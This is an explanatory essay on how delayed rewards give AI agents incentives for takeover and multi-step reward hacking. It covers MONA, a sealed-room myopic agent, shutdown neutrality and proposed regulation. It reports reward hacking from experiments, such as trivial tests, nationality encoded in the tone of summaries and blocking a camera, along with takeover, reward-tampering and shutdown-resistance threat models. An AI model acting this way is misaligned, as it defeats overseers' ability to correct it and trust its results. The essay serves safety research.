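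Suppose this other system would mark every customer as renewed if it took over, and the password would raise its chance of taking over by one percentage point. The agent already expects to earn the reward 80% of the time, so a successful takeover would add 0.2 to its expected reward, and giving away the password would add 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A 0.25% chance that staff would discover the leak and set the agent's reward to 0 would cancel this gain. The motive is weak, but the five-minute agent doesn't have it. An agent that usually fails would gain more from a takeover, such as 0.7 for a laboratory agent whose experiments work 30% of the time.

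Redwood Research notes that an agent also needs enough actions within its episode to carry out a takeover, unless it can collude with agents in other episodes. The 90-day support agent has only six replies and must rely on others to finish whatever it starts, so by this standard it is less worrying than its delay suggests. An agent that writes to the customer every week for 90 days could see how a takeover attempt was going and adjust it.

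According to Redwood Research, the risk depends on how long the model thinks its episode is when it has the means to do damage. A company could train a model on five-minute conversations and then have it manage accounts for a year. If the model thinks the whole year is one episode, takeover becomes a more plausible way to earn reward, and the short training episodes offer little protection. Shortening training episodes therefore helps only if the model assumes the same limit applies in deployment.

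### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a way to keep training short-sighted while still teaching an agent to carry out long plans. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent that manages an account might first persuade a customer to send all her requests through it, and later delete her request to cancel.

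Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximizes the expected return at each step t:

rₜ + E[γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

Purely myopic training keeps only the first term, rₜ, as if the discount factor were 0. The agent then has no reason to set up a trick that pays off later, but it also has no reason to do useful preparation, such as asking for an account number. MONA adds a term that rewards preparation:

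rₜ + Aₜ

Here Aₜ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn a plan with many steps, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer.

The overseer could be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, a prediction market or a research team that takes months to make its assessment. So under MONA a reward can arrive late without depending on late consequences, except through tampering with the assessment.

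Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove what each kind of agent has an incentive to influence. An agent under ordinary training can earn more by choosing an action that changes any later state or reward, while under MONA it can earn more only through the action's effect on the immediate result, the reward for that result and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step.

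### Three experiments

The researchers tested MONA on three tasks, giving it the same rewards as ordinary training. Unlike ordinary training, MONA didn't use rewards for later steps to reinforce earlier ones.

In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the program was mainly the share of these ten tests that it passed. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that a simple program could pass them. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned lower rewards, but its programs did better on the held-back tests.

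The second task was to decide on invented loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application as a summary, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For one Welsh applicant, who earned $355 a year more than she spent, the summary was favorable and cited her very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary emphasized how little money she had left.

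After ordinary training, the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using the applicant's nationality. After training with MONA, the model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. Changing the nationality on test applications made the ordinarily trained model much less accurate and had no effect on the MONA-trained model.

In the third task, an agent in a small simulated grid was supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the episode. By pushing a block in front of the camera, the agent could get both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this, but a fully myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in one block as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task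 well. Even with a lot of noise, there were some horizons at which the agent could do the task without learning to block the camera.

These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it is meant to remove. They are weaker evidence of how much it would reduce performance in ordinary work, because the researchers designed each task to contain a multi-step trick, and the two language-model tasks had only two steps.

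The programming result also depends on the overseer preferring thorough tests to trivial ones. Trivial tests are correct, so an overseer who judged only correctness would approve of both equally. Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, and that this was probably the main reason MONA avoided the trick. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers the preference realistic, since a person would also find it odd to see the same test case repeatedly. But when an overseer is indifferent between an honest step and the first step of a trick, MONA leaves the choice to the model's existing habits.

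Filan also raised Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who approves an action imagines where it will lead, and may misjudge the imagined result. Suppose an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and it points towards propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer might approve because she expects the book to sell well, and the system would then learn a manipulative long-term plan from myopic updates. Lindner had argued earlier in the interview that the preparations for such plans will usually look worse to people than honest work. He accepted that a superhuman system might find ways to make them look good, but said that the training gives it no incentive to do so. That answer is more convincing for tricks that rely on a later reward than for Ngo's example, in which the approval itself rewards the plan.

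### What the retention agent would lose

To use MONA, the support agent's company would have graders judge each reply by how likely it seems to keep the customer, instead of rewarding the agent for a renewal on day 90.

Suppose customers who take the agent's advice to switch to a cheaper plan are five percentage points more likely to renew, but graders expect the advice to make people leave. An effect that large would show up in the 90-day rewards, and training could reinforce the advice. With MONA, the graders would keep giving the advice low scores, so the agent wouldn't learn to give it, no matter how many customers it served.

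The loss also extends to mistakes that graders can't see. For example, graders would approve of promising refunds that the billing department never pays, whereas a 90-day reward would penalize those promises when customers cancelled. The false promise takes only one step, and MONA isn't designed to prevent single-step reward hacking. The hindsight simulation described earlier addresses this kind of mistake by showing evaluators a simulated outcome. Farquhar and colleagues argue that outcome-based feedback makes multi-step tricks possible again. They would rather keep judging actions in advance and make overseers better at spotting single-step tricks.

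In return, MONA protects the company against ways of getting renewals that it wouldn't want, such as making the cancellation page hard to find, because later renewals can't outweigh the graders' disapproval.

Silver and Sutton's claim that human prejudgement caps an agent's performance is a serious objection to MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues largely accept it. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. But the rules of Go define winning exactly. When a reward only imperfectly measures what people want, a strategy nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well a reward such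 as a renewal on day 90 measures what the company wants.

The cap is also somewhat higher than the overseer's own ability, because she may recognize a good reply that she wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if approval correctly measures how well the expert would do after each possible action. With perfect approval, the agent would do as well as possible. Accurate approval is hard to get for retention, however, because a grader can't estimate an effect of half a percentage point by reading a transcript.

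The company could recover part of the loss by running trials with its human staff. If customers stay longer when staff suggest a cheaper plan, graders can start to approve of that advice based on evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own actions.

Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems much more capable than today's. They don't recommend it for current systems because they think developers can still notice and correct most reward hacking before it does serious harm. MONA also doesn't guarantee good motives. Its approval signal rewards actions for their long-term prospects, so training may still give a model goals that extend beyond the episode.

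### When approval depends on results

A company might try to improve the graders' forecasts by checking what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the model rewrote an application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision determined how much approval the rewrite received. The model soon learned to hide the nationality in its tone again, because the frozen copy used the tone to make more accurate decisions.

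They therefore rank kinds of approval by how much each depends on results. In the safest kind, an overseer asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself. She can allow more strategies by predicting how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. At the other extreme, she waits for the real outcome and passes it back as approval, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. For the support agent, that would mean waiting until day 90.

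Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to explore the middle of this range in the grid with the camera. He reanalysed the original team's data, which included neural-network agents. Ordinary training produced the trick 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. Under MONA with perfect approval, those rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One model predicted how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to be part of cheating, and the difference between the two was the reward. His best agent never cheated but did what he intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the poor performance to too little training. The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety,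 because an agent that can barely do the task may not be able to cheat either. Longer runs would show whether learned approval can produce useful behaviour without cheating.

Redwood Research suggests using MONA to change what a reward-seeker pursues. If each action receives its own approval, training may produce a model that pursues only the return for its current action and doesn't try to help its other actions. The developer could then set approval to zero in deployment, so that every action shares the final reward and the agent works normally. Taking over with one action would be nearly impossible, but the model might still collude across several actions, and Redwood is not much reassured by how difficult that would be. The method would limit how many actions work towards a shared goal, but if the final reward came on day 90, the model would still have reason, at each action, to influence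 events until then.

### A deadline for rewards

MONA's horizon doesn't have to be a single step. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts real rewards for the next m steps and uses approval for everything after that:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵐrₜ₊ₘ + Aₜ₊ₘ₊₁

Ordinary discounting only shrinks late rewards, so a large enough one could still influence training. A fixed cut-off excludes all later rewards, whatever their size.

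The support agent's company could set a cut-off in days instead of steps, counting only what happens up to day 7 and then asking a grader to estimate the customer's prospects. This would catch problems that appear within a week, such as a login that doesn't work. But the agent could still earn reward by postponing trouble past day 7, for example with a discount that expires on day 10. A grader who checks the account on day 7 can allow for a recorded expiry date, but not for an unrecorded promise.

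In the camera task, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made the trick more likely. This pattern isn't guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues construct a simple decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. An agent may also learn the first half of a long trick because that half happens to be rewarded before the cut-off. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for the whole trick.

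A cut-off also has to be final. Carlsmith warns that if developers edit old rewards, a model may learn the goal that nobody ever changes its recorded reward in the database, which would give it a reason to keep control of that database indefinitely.

### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose confining the entire episode to a sealed room that contains a computer and a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. Any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

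The agent chooses actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. It may understand the outside world very well, but it can't affect that world until the door opens. By then the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside the room can't increase them.

The agent might, however, suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to persuade the operator to do something after leaving that would eventually change the stored number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience fits both possibilities equally well.

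The agent keeps many models of the world and acts on the most probable one, so Cohen and colleagues try to make models in which outside events affect the episode's rewards less probable. They multiply each model's initial probability by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for every unit of memory it needs to simulate an episode. With β = 0.5, ten extra units make a model about 1,000 times less probable. Models in which outside events affect the rewards should need extra memory, because they have to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Assuming that this holds for every sufficiently accurate model, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually stop using such models, with a probability that gets closer to 1 as β gets smaller. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor.

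The guarantee applies only in the long run. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before then. It also acknowledges that the design isn't practical, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. It argues that the design still matters because no other algorithm for general intelligence has a comparable proof, and that it will become relevant once developers can build workable approximations.

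The closed room doesn't work when a reward depends on outside events. To earn a reward for a renewal, the agent has to reach the customer, and news of her decision has to come back before the episode ends, so the door must open while the reward is still outstanding. During those 90 days, the agent can raise its reward by changing her decision or the company's record of it, which makes power over the outside world useful again.

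The laboratory agent could work in the room if the operator rewarded its proposal before leaving. The reward would again be a human judgement made in advance, so it would cap performance in the way Silver and Sutton describe. Technicians could still run the experiment, and the operator could type in the result at the start of a later episode. The agent would learn from the result without receiving any reward for the earlier proposal. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar procedure, in which operators who discover that a proposal was faulty return with a better understanding of the problem and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal.

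This suits research better than customer support. Michael Cohen told the Center for AI Policy in an interview that people could build such an agent, but that it would be closed off and so couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency.

### Neutrality about trajectory length

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues) aims for an agent that doesn't care how long it runs, so that it won't resist when people shut it down. The paper doesn't try to shorten episodes. Its proposed agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The agent counts as having no preference between two trajectories if it chooses between them at random.

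They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. In one grid, a run ends after four steps, or after eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only by pressing it. The agent goes through the same grid many times in a series. Its reward for a run is the share it collected of the coins available for the length it chose, multiplied by

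λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and λ is 0.9. Suppose the agent has chosen the long version eight times and the short one twice in ten runs. On the eleventh run, the factor is 0.9³, or about 0.73, for the long version and 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37, for the short one. The short run now earns almost twice as much as the long one for the same share of coins. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't tell which run it is in. Its best policy is to choose each length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

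The agents learned to do both, and needed only slightly more runs to collect coins effectively than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Thornley and colleagues hope that advanced systems will also need little extra training, but results from tiny grids are weak evidence of that.

They argue that an agent that chooses lengths at random need not resist shutdown at random. Outside a gridworld, they say, every action leaves some chance of both a short and a long run. Under further plausible conditions, they argue, an agent without preferences between lengths will never give anything up to make one more likely, and resisting shutdown means giving something up.

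For delayed rewards, the bigger problem is that trajectory length here means how long the agent runs before shutdown. The support agent finishes after three minutes, so it could be completely indifferent to a longer conversation and still want someone to alter the customer's record on day 89. Neutrality would be more useful for an agent that manages an account for months, since that agent might otherwise resist replacement to secure its reward. But the training takes many runs in sequence. The experiments used 64 per series, and 64 consecutive 90-day runs would take almost 16 years, so a company would have to train in simulation or adapt the method to accounts that run at the same time.

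### Restricting long-term planning agents

The remaining proposal would limit which systems developers may build. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that an advanced agent trained to maximize reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if they might withhold that reward. They extend this concern to all long-term planning agents. They propose forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable ones and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them.

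According to the host of the Center for AI Policy interview, the article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen told him that tests can't settle whether a very capable agent of this kind is safe, because an agent that recognizes a test has reason to behave well until it is in use. Testers also can't safely give it a real opportunity to escape control, because the agent might succeed.

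The main objection is that the rule would also ban harmless and useful systems. Cohen accepts this, and says that some long-term planning agents could be "magnificent" but that nobody yet knows how to build those reliably. The ban would apply only above a certain capability level, which regulators would have to estimate from indirect measures. Cohen would relax it once researchers could show that such agents were safe.

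The definition depends on what a system is designed to do, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule just by giving rewards early. If a company trains an agent on graders' same-day estimates of whether customers will stay three years, it is still designing the agent to pursue a three-year goal. The 90-day support agent is harder to classify, because its reward depends on distant results but it may have learned only which answers tend to precede renewals, without planning. A regulator would also have to decide whether 90 days is a long time horizon.

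*Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions that agents take autonomously. These sequences would be easier to check than what a system is designed to prefer, but the proposal ignores the reward delay. The laboratory agent's 200 tool calls would count for far more than the support agent's six replies, even though the support agent's reward depends on events over a period about twice as long.
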